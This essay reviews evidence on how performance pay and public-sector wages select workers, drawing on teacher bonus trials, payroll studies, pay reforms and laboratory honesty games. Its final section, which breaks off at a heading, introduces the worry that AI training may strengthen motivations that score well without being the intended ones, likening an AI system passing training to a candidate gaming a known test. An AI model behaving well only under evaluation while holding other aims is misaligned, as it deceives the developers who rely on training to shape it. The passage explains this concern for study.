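A teacher who keeps the money in a dictator game may still care about teaching. Among the Rwandan recruits, the rank correlation between giving in the game and pupils' progress was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The simplest explanation is that the performance bonus selected on a trait with little bearing on test results.

The game may also have been a poor measure of a trait that does matter. How many notebooks a person gives away on one afternoon depends on how much they need the money, and these were people in their twenties starting a badly paid job. Leaver and colleagues favour another possibility, that the bonus also attracted people with some useful quality the study did not measure. If so, districts would find it hard to select for that quality themselves, because the college exam scores they see when hiring did not predict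 how much pupils learned, and the marking task predicted it only weakly.

In Uganda, by contrast, the health promoters' motives seemed to matter most in their choice of which households to visit, which BRAC did not reward. The Rwandan scheme measured and paid for attendance, teaching and test results, so selfish and devoted teachers had much the same reason to do those things well. Any harm from recruiting less generous people would be more likely to appear in work that the bonus did not reward, such as comforting an unhappy child or teaching pupils to share. The researchers did not measure pupils' social skills, and they accept that pupils of more self-regarding teachers might become more self-regarding themselves. The result therefore supports performance pay for the measured part of a teacher's job, but does not show whether the critics' fear about the rest is justified.

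### What two years cannot show

Everyone who applied had already trained as a teacher. The advertisements appeared in November 2015 and applications closed in December, so the bonus could not have affected anyone's decision about whether to train. A permanent scheme might affect that decision, which people make years before their first job. People who enjoy competing for prizes might start to train as teachers, and people who dislike being ranked might choose nursing instead. These effects could be much larger than the ones in the experiment, and they could be in either direction.

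Two years is also a short time to see who leaves. Under both bonuses, about 80 per cent of recruits were still at their schools at the start of the second year. Those who left performance-pay schools were not noticeably less skilled or less generous than those who left the others. But these teachers left before the first winners were announced, and a teacher who has lost five years in a row has more reason to quit than one still waiting for the first result. The payment for staying until the end of the year also discouraged everyone from leaving early.

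The performance bonus may also have changed the people who stayed. At the end of the study, recruits who had worked for it gave 4 percentage points less in a second dictator game than those on the fixed bonus, after adjusting for what they gave in the first (p = 0.06). Psychologists have long suspected that paying for results can weaken people's own motives for doing the work, and this result is weak evidence that it does. Unless a longer trial measured recruits' motives on arrival, as this experiment did, it would be hard to tell such a change from selection.

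### Letting teachers choose in Pakistan

The Rwandan design also can't identify which recruits the performance bonus attracted. Most would probably have applied whichever bonus their district advertised, since either was worth only about 3 per cent of salary on average. Suppose that one recruit in five came because of the performance bonus and raised pupils' results by 0.10 standard deviations more than the person they replaced. The average for all recruits would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, which no experiment with 18 markets could detect.

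Brown and Andrabi's experiment avoids this problem because teachers stated which contract they wanted. About 7,000 teachers in 243 private schools chose between a fixed raise and one that depended on performance, and the researchers then assigned contracts to schools at random. Some teachers who wanted performance pay therefore worked without it, and some who did not want it received it. Brown (2025) lists the study, *Inducing Positive Selection through Performance Pay*, as a working paper.

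This produces the same four cells as in Rwanda, except that the rows divide teachers by the type of pay they asked for. Among teachers on fixed pay, those who had asked for performance pay were better teachers. They had no bonus to work for, so the difference reflects ability. Performance pay also raised results more among teachers who had asked for it than among the others. This is selection on responsiveness, which did not appear in Rwanda.

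Teachers knew more about both qualities than their principals did, which matters because a principal who could already identify the best teachers would not need the contract to reveal them. Sorting was stronger among teachers who could change jobs more easily. Teachers' knowledge of their own quality was incomplete, and sorting was also stronger among those who knew it better. Telling teachers how much their pupils have progressed might therefore make a bonus scheme more selective at little expense.

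That finding may help explain the weak selection in Rwanda. The Pakistani teachers had already taught, but the Rwandan applicants were mostly new to the job and had little idea how they would rank against experienced colleagues. A graduate who does not know whether she will be among the top 20 per cent has no strong reason to prefer one advertisement to the other.

Brown and Andrabi estimate that the total effect of performance pay on test scores, including sorting, is twice its direct effect on existing staff. A school deciding whether to adopt performance pay should use the larger figure. A government should be more cautious with that figure, because when a good teacher moves to a school with a bonus, another school loses that teacher. Sorting benefits pupils as a whole only if the bonus brings better people into teaching, keeps good teachers in the profession, or drives out bad ones.

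Choosing between two contracts from the same employer also differs from choosing a career. The Pakistani teachers already had jobs and could pick performance pay without giving anything up. The experiment is good evidence that teachers know something useful about themselves and act on it, but weaker evidence about how a student decides between teaching and banking.

### What the bonus rewards

How a school measures performance affects what its teachers neglect, and possibly which teachers it attracts. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, Andrabi and Brown (2022) compared two forms of performance pay in 230 Pakistani schools, one based on pupils' test scores and the other on the manager's evaluation of the teacher. Both raised test scores by similar amounts. But according to J-PAL, pay based on test scores harmed pupils' social and emotional development, while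 pay based on evaluations had a small positive effect on it.

This is mainly an effort effect, since the schools already had their teachers, but it shows that test scores can rise while pupils lose something the tests do not cover. If a bonus based on tests also attracted the teachers most willing to neglect everything else, selection would add to the damage. The Rwandan scheme put half its weight on attendance, planning and classroom practice, which may have limited the problem, but the evidence includes no measure of pupils' other skills, so we cannot tell whether it did.

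*Teacher Performance Pay* describes a government trial in the 600 public primary schools with the lowest exam scores in Punjab. The trial offered yearly bonuses based on each school's overall exam results, exam participation and enrolment. More pupils sat the exams and, by the third year, more children enrolled in the first grade, but scores did not clearly improve. Under a school-wide bonus, each teacher receives only a small part of the reward for their own work. For the same reason, such a bonus probably does little to select for able teachers, because an able teacher gains little more from it than a colleague at the same school who does nothing.

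A bonus can also favour teachers who already have good pupils. *Teacher Performance-Based Incentives and Learning Inequality* (Filmer, Habyarimana and Sabarwal, 2025) reports modest average gains from paying teachers for results in Tanzanian secondary schools, but the gains went mostly to schools and students who were already doing better. Paying students alone produced no gains. The trial was about effort, but its unequal results suggest a risk for recruitment. If bonuses are easier to earn with strong pupils, the best teachers have a reason to avoid the schools that need them most. Rwanda's scheme removes much of that reason by comparing pupils with others who started at the same level.

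To counter the risk, Texas has since 2019 given its most effective teachers an official designation that brings extra pay, with more for those who work in disadvantaged schools. Massey (2026), in *Incentives, Credentials, and the Limits of Teacher Sorting*, studies this scheme, which is a statewide reform rather than an experiment. Teachers keep the designation when they change schools, so it also shows other employers that they are effective. Massey, in *Teacher Sorting and Preferences over School Disadvantage*, finds that the designation gives effective teachers better outside options, but that the additional pay in disadvantaged schools is too small to draw them there.

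## Evidence from payrolls, pay reforms and elections

Field experiments on recruitment seldom follow staff for more than two years or cover more than a small part of a labour market. Company payrolls, school records and election results can cover much longer periods. They include people who leave a job as well as those who take one, and statewide records can follow someone from one employer to the next. But nobody assigned the pay at random, so researchers must find cases where similar people faced different pay for reasons unrelated to their work. The records also rarely measure motive, so they can show that a pay scheme attracted more productive people but usually not whether those people cared about the job.

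### Piece rates at Safelite

The best-known payroll study is about Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces broken car windows. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate averaging about $20 per window. It guaranteed them about $11 an hour, close to the old wage, in weeks when their piece-rate earnings came to less. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used monthly output records for 3,707 installers over 19 months.

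Piece rates appeal most to fast workers. In Lazear's model, the pay guarantee also keeps the job about as attractive as before to the slowest workers, so both the average and the spread of staff ability should rise.

Following the same workers over time lets researchers separate this change from the effort effect. Suppose a firm has a slow installer who fits two windows a day and a fast one who fits four. After the switch to piece rates, the slow installer leaves, the fast one speeds up to five, and a newcomer also fits five. Average output rises from three windows a day to five, but the installer who stayed gained only one. The rest of the rise comes from replacing the slow installer.

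At Safelite, average output rose from 2.69 windows a day under hourly pay to 3.23 under piece rates. Demand for car glass varies with the weather and the season, so Lazear adjusted for the month and year, which gave a gain of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. The gain fell to 0.20 when he also compared each installer's output only with the same installer's output at other times. A change in staff can't produce the 0.20, so Lazear attributes it to effort. The remaining 0.16 reflects differences between the people who worked under the two schemes.

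Lazear (1996) treats these figures as gains of 36 and 20 per cent, but a logarithmic gain of 0.36 is an increase of about 43 per cent, and 0.20 is about 22 per cent. Lazear (2000), the published version of *Performance Pay and Productivity*, puts the total at 44 per cent. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis (2026), in *Incentives and Selection*, describe roughly half of that gain as selection, as economists usually do when they cite the study.

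The half of the gain attributed to selection is less certain than this suggests. Safelite introduced piece rates in lower-wage areas first, and Lazear accepts that this order explains some of the total gain. If installers in those areas were already faster, they would have spent more months on piece rates than other installers, and their greater speed could be mistaken for a selection effect.

The effort estimate may also partly reflect other changes at the company, because new managers had recently taken over, although Lazear writes that it has no other interpretation. His adjustment for month and year removes changes that affected every branch at once, but it would not remove the effect of reorganising a branch at the same time as changing its pay. The estimate also comes only from installers who worked under both schemes. Those who disliked piece rates may have left quickly, so the effect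 on everyone who had been on the hourly wage could have been smaller.

Lazear found more direct evidence of selection in the records of who left. Productive installers were less likely to leave than slow ones, and the difference grew under piece rates. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent, almost entirely because people who took more of it left and people who took less replaced them.

The evidence on new recruits is weaker. Installers hired after the switch averaged 3.00 windows a day on piece rates, compared with 3.17 for those hired earlier. Lazear argues that the newcomers were better once their inexperience is taken into account. But his estimate of the value of experience is probably too high because, as he recognises, it partly reflects bad installers leaving.

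Safelite was also a favourable case for piece rates because badly fitted windscreens tend to break soon afterwards, and the installer responsible had to replace them without pay. In a job where faults are harder to trace, a piece rate might retain fast but careless workers, and in the payroll data this would look like an improvement.

Even when careful work is easy to check, stronger incentives can make selection worse. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis show that a new contract raises the share of skilled recruits only if it increases skilled applicants by a larger percentage than unskilled ones. Suppose 80 skilled and 20 unskilled people apply for a job, and a bonus attracts 16 more skilled applicants and 10 more unskilled ones. Most of the newcomers are skilled, but the skilled share of the pool falls from 80 to 76 per cent. This can happen even if skilled workers gain more from the bonus, because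 many of them may have applied already.

Castro-Pires and Georgiadis suggest judging selection by the share of all applicants who pass the employer's screening test. If skilled applicants are more likely to pass, selection has improved only if that share has risen. The employer can check this without knowing how accurate the test is. Payroll records aren't enough, because they leave out the applicants who failed.

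### Wisconsin's teachers

Until 2011, each public school district in Wisconsin paid its teachers on a schedule negotiated with their union and based only on seniority and qualifications. A law called Act 10 then let districts set pay as they wished, and by 2015 about half of them had abandoned the schedules. Biasi (2021), in *The Labor Market for Teachers under Different Pay Schemes*, compares these flexible-pay districts with the rest. Existing union agreements expired at different times, which helped her separate the effects of flexible pay from those of other events.

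Biasi measures a teacher's quality by *value-added*, the teacher's estimated contribution to the growth in pupils' test scores. Wisconsin's districts didn't calculate value-added, but those with flexible pay began paying more to teachers with high value-added. Head teachers and administrators could apparently recognise good teaching without it.

Biasi's 2018 working paper of the same title compares two nearby districts, Appleton and Oshkosh. Before the reform, a teacher with a master's degree and four years' experience earned about $47,000 in Appleton and $45,800 in Oshkosh. Afterwards, Appleton paid such teachers between $44,000 and $68,000, while Oshkosh, which kept a salary schedule, paid between $39,000 and $43,000. Ten teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton in the four years after the reform, compared with four in the four years before it. All ten had above-median value-added, and their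 pay rose by an average of 16 per cent. The five who moved the other way were all below the median.

The pattern was similar across the state. In *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets* (Education Next), Biasi reports that teacher moves between districts more than doubled. The share of teachers leaving the public schools each year rose from 5 to 9 per cent, and those who left flexible-pay districts were far less effective than those who left other districts.

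To isolate selection, Biasi gave each teacher a fixed score based on results before the reform, so a district's average could change only if its staff changed. She then let the scores change after the reform, so that the average also reflected changes in effort. Average value-added rose by 0.11 standard deviations in flexible-pay districts compared with the others, and she attributes about 60 per cent of this to selection and 40 per cent to effort. Pupils' test scores rose less, by 0.05 standard deviations over five years.

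The main weakness of this comparison is that districts chose their own pay schemes. A district with ambitious leaders might have adopted flexible pay and improved its schools in other ways. Biasi found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the reform. She estimates that unmeasured changes explain at most 7 per cent of the main effect, but that calculation extrapolates from the differences she could measure.

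Act 10 also made teachers pay more towards their pensions and health insurance, and the share of eligible teachers who retired each year rose from 15 to 34 per cent. The higher contributions applied in every district, so they don't easily explain why the teachers who left flexible-pay districts were weaker than those who left other districts. But because of these contributions, much of the overall rise in departures had little to do with rewarding good teaching.

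Flexible pay also seems to have rewarded bargaining. Men with high value-added earned more after the reform, but women with high value-added did not, even though women's average value-added was slightly higher. In a survey, women were less likely than men to have negotiated their pay. Over time, such a scheme might select for people who like to negotiate, and that trait has no obvious connection with teaching.

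Act 10 may also have changed who trained to teach. The Rwandan experiment came too late to affect that decision. In *Union Reform, Performance Pay, and New Teacher Supply*, Baron (2019) found that Wisconsin's universities and colleges increased the number of teaching degrees they awarded by about 20 per cent relative to similar states. All of the increase came from selective universities. But Biasi found no sign that new teachers in the state's schools had attended more selective colleges. Some of the extra graduates may not have started teaching during the period Biasi studied, or may have found other work. The wave of retirements also created vacancies, which could have attracted students even without performance pay.

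In earlier work, Baron found that Act 10 greatly reduced test scores at first, mainly because so many teachers left at once. This is compatible with Biasi's results, since flexible-pay districts could do better than other districts while schools across the state did worse than before.

*Equilibrium in the Market for Public School Teachers* (Biasi, Fu and Stromme, 2025) reviews evidence from reforms in other countries and reports mixed results. Schools in England became better at keeping teachers after performance pay replaced national pay scales. In Sweden, individual pay bargaining had no effect on who joined, stayed or left, probably because it did not lead to higher pay for better teachers, according to Biasi's working paper.

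### Dismissing low-rated teachers in Washington

Wisconsin's flexible-pay districts improved partly because weak teachers chose to leave. In Washington, D.C., the public schools also dismissed teachers under their evaluation and bonus system, IMPACT. *The Effects of Teacher Reform on Student Achievement*, citing work by Dee and Wyckoff, reports that over five years more than 4 per cent of teachers lost their jobs for poor performance. Hundreds more left voluntarily after a low rating.

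Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, estimated that replacing low-rated teachers who left raised pupils' achievement by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. The average gain across all departures was 0.08 in mathematics, because results tended to fall when other teachers left, though the fall was not statistically significant. James and Wyckoff, in *Teacher Evaluation and Teacher Turnover*, report that effective teachers seldom left and that those who did rarely gave the evaluation system as a reason.

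These gains depended on finding better replacements. A large city may find them fairly easily, but a remote district that dismissed its weakest teachers might have nobody better to hire. The risk of dismissal may also put people off training to teach. Kraft and colleagues, cited by Baron, found that when American states repealed job protections for teachers, fewer people completed teaching degrees at less selective universities. If those students would have made weaker teachers, losing them might raise the average quality of teachers, but schools would still have fewer people to choose from.

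### Politicians' pay

Some countries set local politicians' pay by town population, so researchers can compare towns on either side of a threshold, as in the study of Peru's teacher bonus. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

In Brazil, a constitutional amendment capped local legislators' salaries according to their municipality's population. In *Motivating Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2009) found that higher salaries increased competition for seats, and that the winners had more education and political experience. Their 2008 version of the paper reported that better-paid legislators also stayed in office longer and passed more bills, and that their municipalities provided more public goods. The evidence on public goods is more persuasive, because the number of bills is a doubtful measure of good government.

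Higher pay may attract more capable candidates, but it also gives the same politician more reason to please voters and keep the seat. Term limits offer a way to separate these effects, because a politician who can't stand again has no reason to court votes for the sake of the salary. If better-paid politicians still perform better in their final term, the difference should come from who they are.

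For example, suppose mayors in better-paid towns save 5 euros more per inhabitant than other mayors in their first term, and 4 euros more in their second and final term. Selection would then account for 4 euros and the wish for re-election for 1. But all second-term mayors have already won re-election, and voters may have removed more of the weak mayors in one group of towns than in the other, so it is best to follow the same mayors through both terms.

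Gagliarducci and Nannicini (2013), in *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?*, used Italy's two-term limit to separate selection from incentives. Higher pay attracted more educated candidates for mayor, and most of its effect on performance came from selection. In the 2008 version, they report that better-paid mayors reduced taxes, charges and current spending per inhabitant without reducing investment. They interpret this as greater efficiency. They may be right, but lower current spending can also mean fewer services, which some residents would consider worse government.

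Population thresholds can be misleading if other rules change at the same point, because a different voting system, for example, could affect who stands for office as much as a mayor's higher pay could. Gagliarducci and Nannicini therefore used only the threshold of 5,000 inhabitants, the only one where they could isolate a rise in pay. This makes their estimate more credible, but it applies to small towns, where salary may matter more to potential candidates than in a city whose mayor has more power and prestige.

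### When talent only moves

As with the Pakistani schools, one district's gain from sorting can be another's loss. A comparison between Appleton and Oshkosh counts each of the ten moves twice, because a move raises teacher quality in one district and lowers it in the other, without improving the average across the area.

Biasi's working paper uses a model of the job market to estimate that the workforce would improve much less if every district in Wisconsin rewarded good teaching than if a single district did. If all districts pay more for quality, good teachers have less reason to move, and the only improvement comes from weak teachers leaving the profession. The first districts to adopt flexible pay may therefore lose their advantage as others copy them. But the model leaves out changes in effort and in who trains to teach, so it may understate the benefit of a statewide reform.

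A move can also produce a real gain if the person is more useful in the new job. A fast installer on an hourly wage has little reason to work fast, and may fit more windows after moving to Safelite. Teachers may do better with some pupils than others. Biasi, Fu and Stromme estimate a correlation of 0.67 between a teacher's value-added for high-achieving pupils and for low-achieving pupils, so teachers who are good with one group are usually good with the other, but there are many exceptions.

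In an invented example, two districts each need one teacher. The table shows how many points each teacher would add to pupils' test scores.

| | District with high-achieving pupils | District with low-achieving pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 9 |
| Owen | 6 | 2 |

Nadia is better than Owen in both districts, but the pupils gain 15 points in total if she teaches the low achievers and 12 if she teaches the high achievers. Hiring her instead of Owen adds 7 points in the district with low-achieving pupils and 4 in the other. The district with low-achieving pupils may still lose her if the other district has more money or if she prefers to teach high achievers, as most teachers in Wisconsin do.

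Biasi and colleagues estimate that giving every Wisconsin district control over pay would match teachers to pupils better, but would raise overall achievement by only 0.04 per cent. It would also widen the gap between high and low achievers, and results would fall in districts with many low-achieving pupils. They also simulated state-funded bonuses that reward teachers for their pupils' progress, with more for progress by low achievers. With well-chosen rates, these bonuses would slightly benefit both high and low achievers.

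## Laboratory games and surveys of job seekers and officials

In a laboratory, researchers can measure the motives and attitudes that payroll records leave out. They can also test people's ability and let them choose between pay schemes in the same session. But the work lasts only minutes, and most participants are students.

### Choosing a pay scheme

Dohmen and Falk (2011), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, had 360 students in Bonn multiply numbers such as 7 and 89 in their heads. The students first worked for five minutes at 10 points (€0.17) per correct answer, as a measure of ability. They also guessed how many of the 19 others in their session had done better, and earned more if they guessed well. They then chose how to be paid for ten more minutes of the same work, either a fixed 400 points or a second scheme that differed between sessions.

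| Alternative to the fixed 400 points | Share who chose it | Average earlier score of those who chose it | Average earlier score of those who chose fixed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate: 10 points per correct answer | 61% | 27.3 | 13.8 |
| Tournament: 1,300 points for the better of two players, nothing for the other | 50% | 26.0 | 16.4 |
| Revenue sharing: two players earn 10 points per correct answer and split the total equally | 63% | 25.9 | 14.9 |

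A student who expected to solve more than 40 problems in ten minutes would earn more from the piece rate, so able students chose it. They also tended to choose revenue sharing, even though they might have to split their earnings with a weak partner.

The students on the piece rate solved 60.6 problems on average, and those who had chosen fixed pay instead solved 29.5. If both groups had kept to their earlier pace, the gap would have been 27 problems, so selection on ability can account for most of the actual gap of 31. The students on fixed pay said they had made much less effort than before, but their pace did not fall, and practice may have made up for some slacking.

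Dohmen and Falk also found that, among students of similar ability, each extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of willingness to take risks raised the chance of choosing the piece rate by about 5 percentage points and the tournament by about 9. Willingness to take risks made no clear difference to the chance of choosing revenue sharing. Students who ranked themselves one place higher than others of the same ability were about 3 percentage points more likely to enter the tournament, though this estimate is less certain. A tournament may therefore attract overconfident people as well as able ones.

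With the piece rate, attitudes to risk mattered only among students who took longer than average to decide. Someone who solves 35 problems in five minutes should take the piece rate however cautious they are, but someone who solves 20 faces a close decision. Marginal applicants also face close decisions, so a small change in an offer may select for willingness to take risks even if most existing staff chose the job for other reasons.

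Forty-six per cent of the women chose an alternative to fixed pay, compared with 70 per cent of the men. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for ability and willingness to take risks. An employer who introduces performance pay could still hire fewer women without intending to.

To see whether kinder people avoid performance pay, the researchers used a *trust game*. One player can send money to another, the researcher triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. Neither was closely related to which pay scheme students chose. Dohmen and Falk (2006), an earlier draft with the same title, had reported that people with social preferences were less likely to enter tournaments, so the result seems to depend on how the data are analysed.

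A large German household survey, which the 2011 paper also uses, suggests the opposite. People who were less inclined to return favours were more likely to have jobs with formal performance reviews, a rough sign of performance pay. The survey can't show whether such people chose those jobs or became that way after taking them. The laboratory experiment has a similar weakness. Students played the trust game and answered the question about risk after learning what they had earned, so winning a tournament may have made some of them feel bolder.

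### Estimating how often people lie

Public employers also worry about honesty, but asking applicants whether they would take bribes is unlikely to help. Several researchers have instead used dice games in which players can win money by lying and no one can prove that they lied.

In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) ran one of these games online with 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on the screen, and was then asked to report the number they had thought of. If the reported number matched the roll, the student earned 2 kroner, about 33 cents.

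An honest player matches the die one time in six, or about 6.7 times in 40 rounds. Suppose a player cheats in a fraction θ of the rounds by claiming a match whatever the die shows, and otherwise tells the truth. The expected share of matches is then 1/6 + (5/6)θ. Rearranging this gives an estimate of the *cheat rate*:

θ = (6/5) × (reported matches/40 − 1/6).

The method is much better at comparing groups than at judging individuals. A player who reports 20 matches has an estimated cheat rate of 40 per cent, and one who reports 10 has a rate of 10 per cent. But an honest player has about a 12 per cent chance of getting 10 or more matches by luck, so it would be unfair to accuse the second player of cheating. A hundred honest players would report about 667 matches in total, and very rarely more than 740. If a group of 100 reported 1,000, many of them must have lied, though nobody could say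 which ones.

Chance can also produce impossible estimates, such as a cheat rate of −5 per cent for an honest player with only 5 matches. Barfort and colleagues keep these negative figures because they offset the positive cheat rates of honest players who were lucky. Rounding them up to zero would make honest groups look dishonest.

### Who wants a government job in India and Denmark

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, used a simpler game with 669 final-year students in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results, earning half a rupee per point. An honest player scores 147 on average and reaches 173 about one time in a hundred. If all the students had been honest, about seven would have reached 173 by luck, but nearly 230 (34 per cent) reported at least that many points.

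Students who reported above-median scores were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job than those who reported lower scores. Students who kept more money for themselves when they could give some to charity were also more likely to want one, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation in the amount kept. Dishonesty was unrelated to ability, so an entrance exam that picked the most able candidates would neither reduce nor worsen the problem.

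The pattern was the reverse in Denmark, where students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight kinds of job had an average cheat rate of 36 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. These opposing conclusions remain in the published versions of the two studies, Hanna and Wang (2017) and Barfort and colleagues (2019).

One possible reason is that a government job is worth more to a dishonest person where officials can easily take bribes, and Denmark regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries. But the two countries probably also differ in how public pay compares with private pay. Danish graduates in these subjects start on about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month less in the public sector than in the private sector, whereas governments in many poorer countries pay more than private employers.

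The Danish data suggest that pay is part of the explanation. Students who ranked wages among the two most important features of a job cheated 8 percentage points more than others and were 20 points less likely to prefer public service. Those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to prefer public service. Adjusting for both traits reduced the honesty gap from 10 points to 7. Low public pay may therefore keep out some dishonest people because they care more about money, which is consistent with the argument for low pay as a filter.

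Barfort and colleagues tested the effect of higher pay by asking the students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, the students who chose the public job had a cheat rate of 31 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the others. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed when the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more.

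On average, an extra 1,000 kroner a month in public pay narrowed the honesty gap by 0.4 percentage points. By that estimate, matching private pay would narrow it by only about 2 points. The government might accept that if higher pay also attracted more capable people, which the study did not test.

These choices were hypothetical, but among the 155 students who had graduated and started work by the end of 2017, stated preferences were good predictors of the sector they had entered. The honesty gap between those in public and private jobs was about as large as before, though with so few people it could have been due to chance.

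### A better-paid public job in Indonesia

Banuri and Keefer (2015), in *Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service*, simulated a small public sector in the laboratory. The 1,723 Indonesian students who took part first received 2,000 tokens, worth about $1.78, and could give any part of them to the Indonesian Red Cross. Their work was dragging sliders to the middle of a computer screen, a task the researchers chose because nobody was likely to enjoy it.

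In one part of the experiment, 187 students at the University of Indonesia chose between two jobs. The "private" job paid them 100 tokens for each slider. The "public" job paid them a flat salary, and each slider earned 100 tokens for the Red Cross. The salary was randomly set at 1,400 tokens a round for some students and 2,200 for others. The table shows how many took the public job.

| Earlier gift to the Red Cross | Took the public job at 1,400 tokens | Took the public job at 2,200 tokens |
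|---|---|---|
| Above average | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Average or below | 13 of 68 (19%) | 21 of 59 (36%) |

The higher salary attracted less generous students without putting off the generous ones. The high-pay leaflet in Uganda put off past volunteers, but the Indonesian students did not have to guess the job's purpose from its pay, because they knew exactly how much each slider was worth to the Red Cross. The difference between the two results fits Deserranno's explanation of the Ugandan one, though moving sliders for a few minutes differs from working as a health promoter in many other ways.

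The effect of the higher salary on the mix of recruits is larger than it first appears. Generous students made up 46 per cent of those who took the public job at the low salary and 43 per cent at the high one, but the group offered the high salary happened to contain more generous students to begin with. If a third of each group had been generous and the percentages in the table had stayed the same, generous students would have made up 55 per cent of recruits at the low salary and 38 per cent at the high one. Even so, the researchers found no clear difference in how hard recruits worked at the two salaries.

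The higher salary did not attract more able students either, probably because about 90 per cent of the group could still earn more in the private job. A government that raises its pay but stays well below private employers could likewise attract more applicants who are less motivated and no more able.

Banuri and Keefer also compared students at the University of Indonesia with those at the State College of Accountancy, who receive free tuition in return for agreeing to work for the government, mostly in the Ministry of Finance. The future officials gave 49 tokens more than the university students, who gave 569 on average, but the difference was only marginally significant. It rose to 89 tokens after adjustments, and the researchers emphasise this larger figure. The smaller figure is probably safer, because one of the adjustments was for wanting to join the public sector, which is an odd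 thing to remove when comparing people who have chosen that sector with people who have not.

The accountancy students had not yet worked as officials, so a government job could not have made them more generous, although their college might have. Indonesia scores poorly on international measures of corruption control, yet its future officials were, if anything, slightly more generous than other students. Corruption alone therefore can't explain the opposite pattern in India.

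### Applicants to the German police

Students who say they want a public job may never apply for one, and serving officials have already been selected and trained. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (*Trust the Police?*, 2016) avoided both problems by contacting everyone who applied to the police academies of two German states, before any interview or test. They compared the applicants with young people from the same region who had the same school-leaving qualification but had not applied. About 1,400 people took part.

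Both players in the trust game began with €100. If the first player sent all of it, the second player had €400 and could either keep everything or return €200, leaving each with €200. As second players, police applicants returned the €200 more often than the comparison group. They also sent more as first players, but this seems to reflect their greater willingness to take risks.

In a second game, participants watched two other people play the trust game and could spend their own money to reward or punish them. Police applicants spent more on both. This is encouraging, because a police force needs officers who will enforce rules even when it is against their own interest. Spending more only on punishment would have been worrying. But these results are averages, so a small number of applicants may still be drawn to the job by the chance to use force, and a few such officers can do a lot of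 harm.

Nobody varied the pay or conditions, so the study can't show what attracted trustworthy people to police work. German police officers have secure posts and generous pensions, and more than 80 per cent of the public say they trust the police. An article from the American Economic Association points out that applicants may have other motives in countries where reports of police corruption are more common.

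### Do these measures predict behaviour at work?

All these findings depend on whether a few minutes of play can predict how a person will do a job. The best evidence that they can comes from 165 government nurses in Karnataka, India, who played Hanna and Wang's dice game for sweets. For an earlier study, inspectors had made surprise visits to their clinics over more than two years. Nurses who reported above-median dice scores were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been at work. A nurse's score was unrelated to the attendance of the doctor at the same clinic, so badly run clinics alone don't explain the result.

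The visits came before the game, however, so the scores did not forecast absence. Nurses who had worked for the government longer also reported higher scores, so the job may have made some of them less honest. On the other hand, luck with the dice blurs the difference between honest and dishonest nurses, so the true link between dishonesty and absence may be stronger than the estimate.

Direct questions were less informative. The nurses said whether they agreed with four statements about bribery and success, such as that it is possible to run a business in India without bribing, but their answers predicted neither their attendance nor their dice scores. However, Danish students who scored higher on a public service motivation questionnaire cheated less in the dice game, by about as much as those who said they wanted a public job. This is somewhat reassuring about the questionnaires used in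 Mexico, although the Danish students had no job to gain by their answers.

How much people donate is a fairly weak guide to how hard they work. When Banuri and Keefer's students moved sliders for the Red Cross without pay, the most generous completed 1.38 more sliders in two minutes than the least generous. But donations accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in how hard students worked relative to their ability. Donations can therefore help detect a difference in effort between large groups, but an employer who used them to choose whom to hire would do hardly better than chance.

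Evidence from real work is mixed on whether prosocial people perform better. Banuri and Keefer report that, in a study by Carpenter and Myers, altruistic people in Vermont were more likely to become volunteer firefighters but no more likely to turn out for a call. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack found that Zambian hairdressers who had been generous in a dictator game sold more condoms for an HIV prevention campaign, except in the group that received no reward for sales. In Rwanda, teachers' generosity was unrelated to their pupils' progress, while in Uganda, more prosocial health promoters stayed longer and did more.

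The measures may work better when they closely match the purpose of the job. The Ugandan measure was based on past volunteering in health care, and the Indonesian students worked for the same charity they had given to. In Rwanda, the measure was a teacher's gift of notebooks, which has less to do with how well the teacher explains a lesson.

### Could applicants fake the results?

The students in these studies could earn a little money by being selfish or dishonest and, unlike real job applicants, had no job at stake. A Danish student who cheated in every round would earn about 67 kroner ($11) more than an honest one, and most people would give up that sum to impress an employer. They could look generous just as cheaply by giving all of a small gift to charity.

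Hanna and Wang suggest that governments could put more weight on qualities other than ability when they recruit, as long as the tests are not so explicit that candidates can game them. The dice game meets that condition only while candidates don't know its purpose. Some of the Danish students already knew about such games, although excluding them did not change the results. Candidates for India's civil service exams often spend years and a lot of money preparing, and a tutor could easily tell them that a total of about 147 looks honest.

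## The argument that AI training selects among motivations

Some AI researchers worry that an AI system could behave well in training for reasons its developers would not like, much as job candidates who know what a test is for can pass it without having the quality the employer wants. They see this as a selection problem, because training can strengthen any motivation that leads to high-scoring behaviour.

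*Reinforcement learning* trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a grader gives the attempt a score, called the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. Over many attempts, this changes the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start reinforcement learning only after *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict a huge amount of text, so they already have many tendencies that rewards can strengthen or weaken.

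Here, a *motivation* is a pattern in an AI system that favours actions the system predicts will lead to a given outcome. The word describes behaviour and does not imply that the system has feelings.

### A child hires an adult

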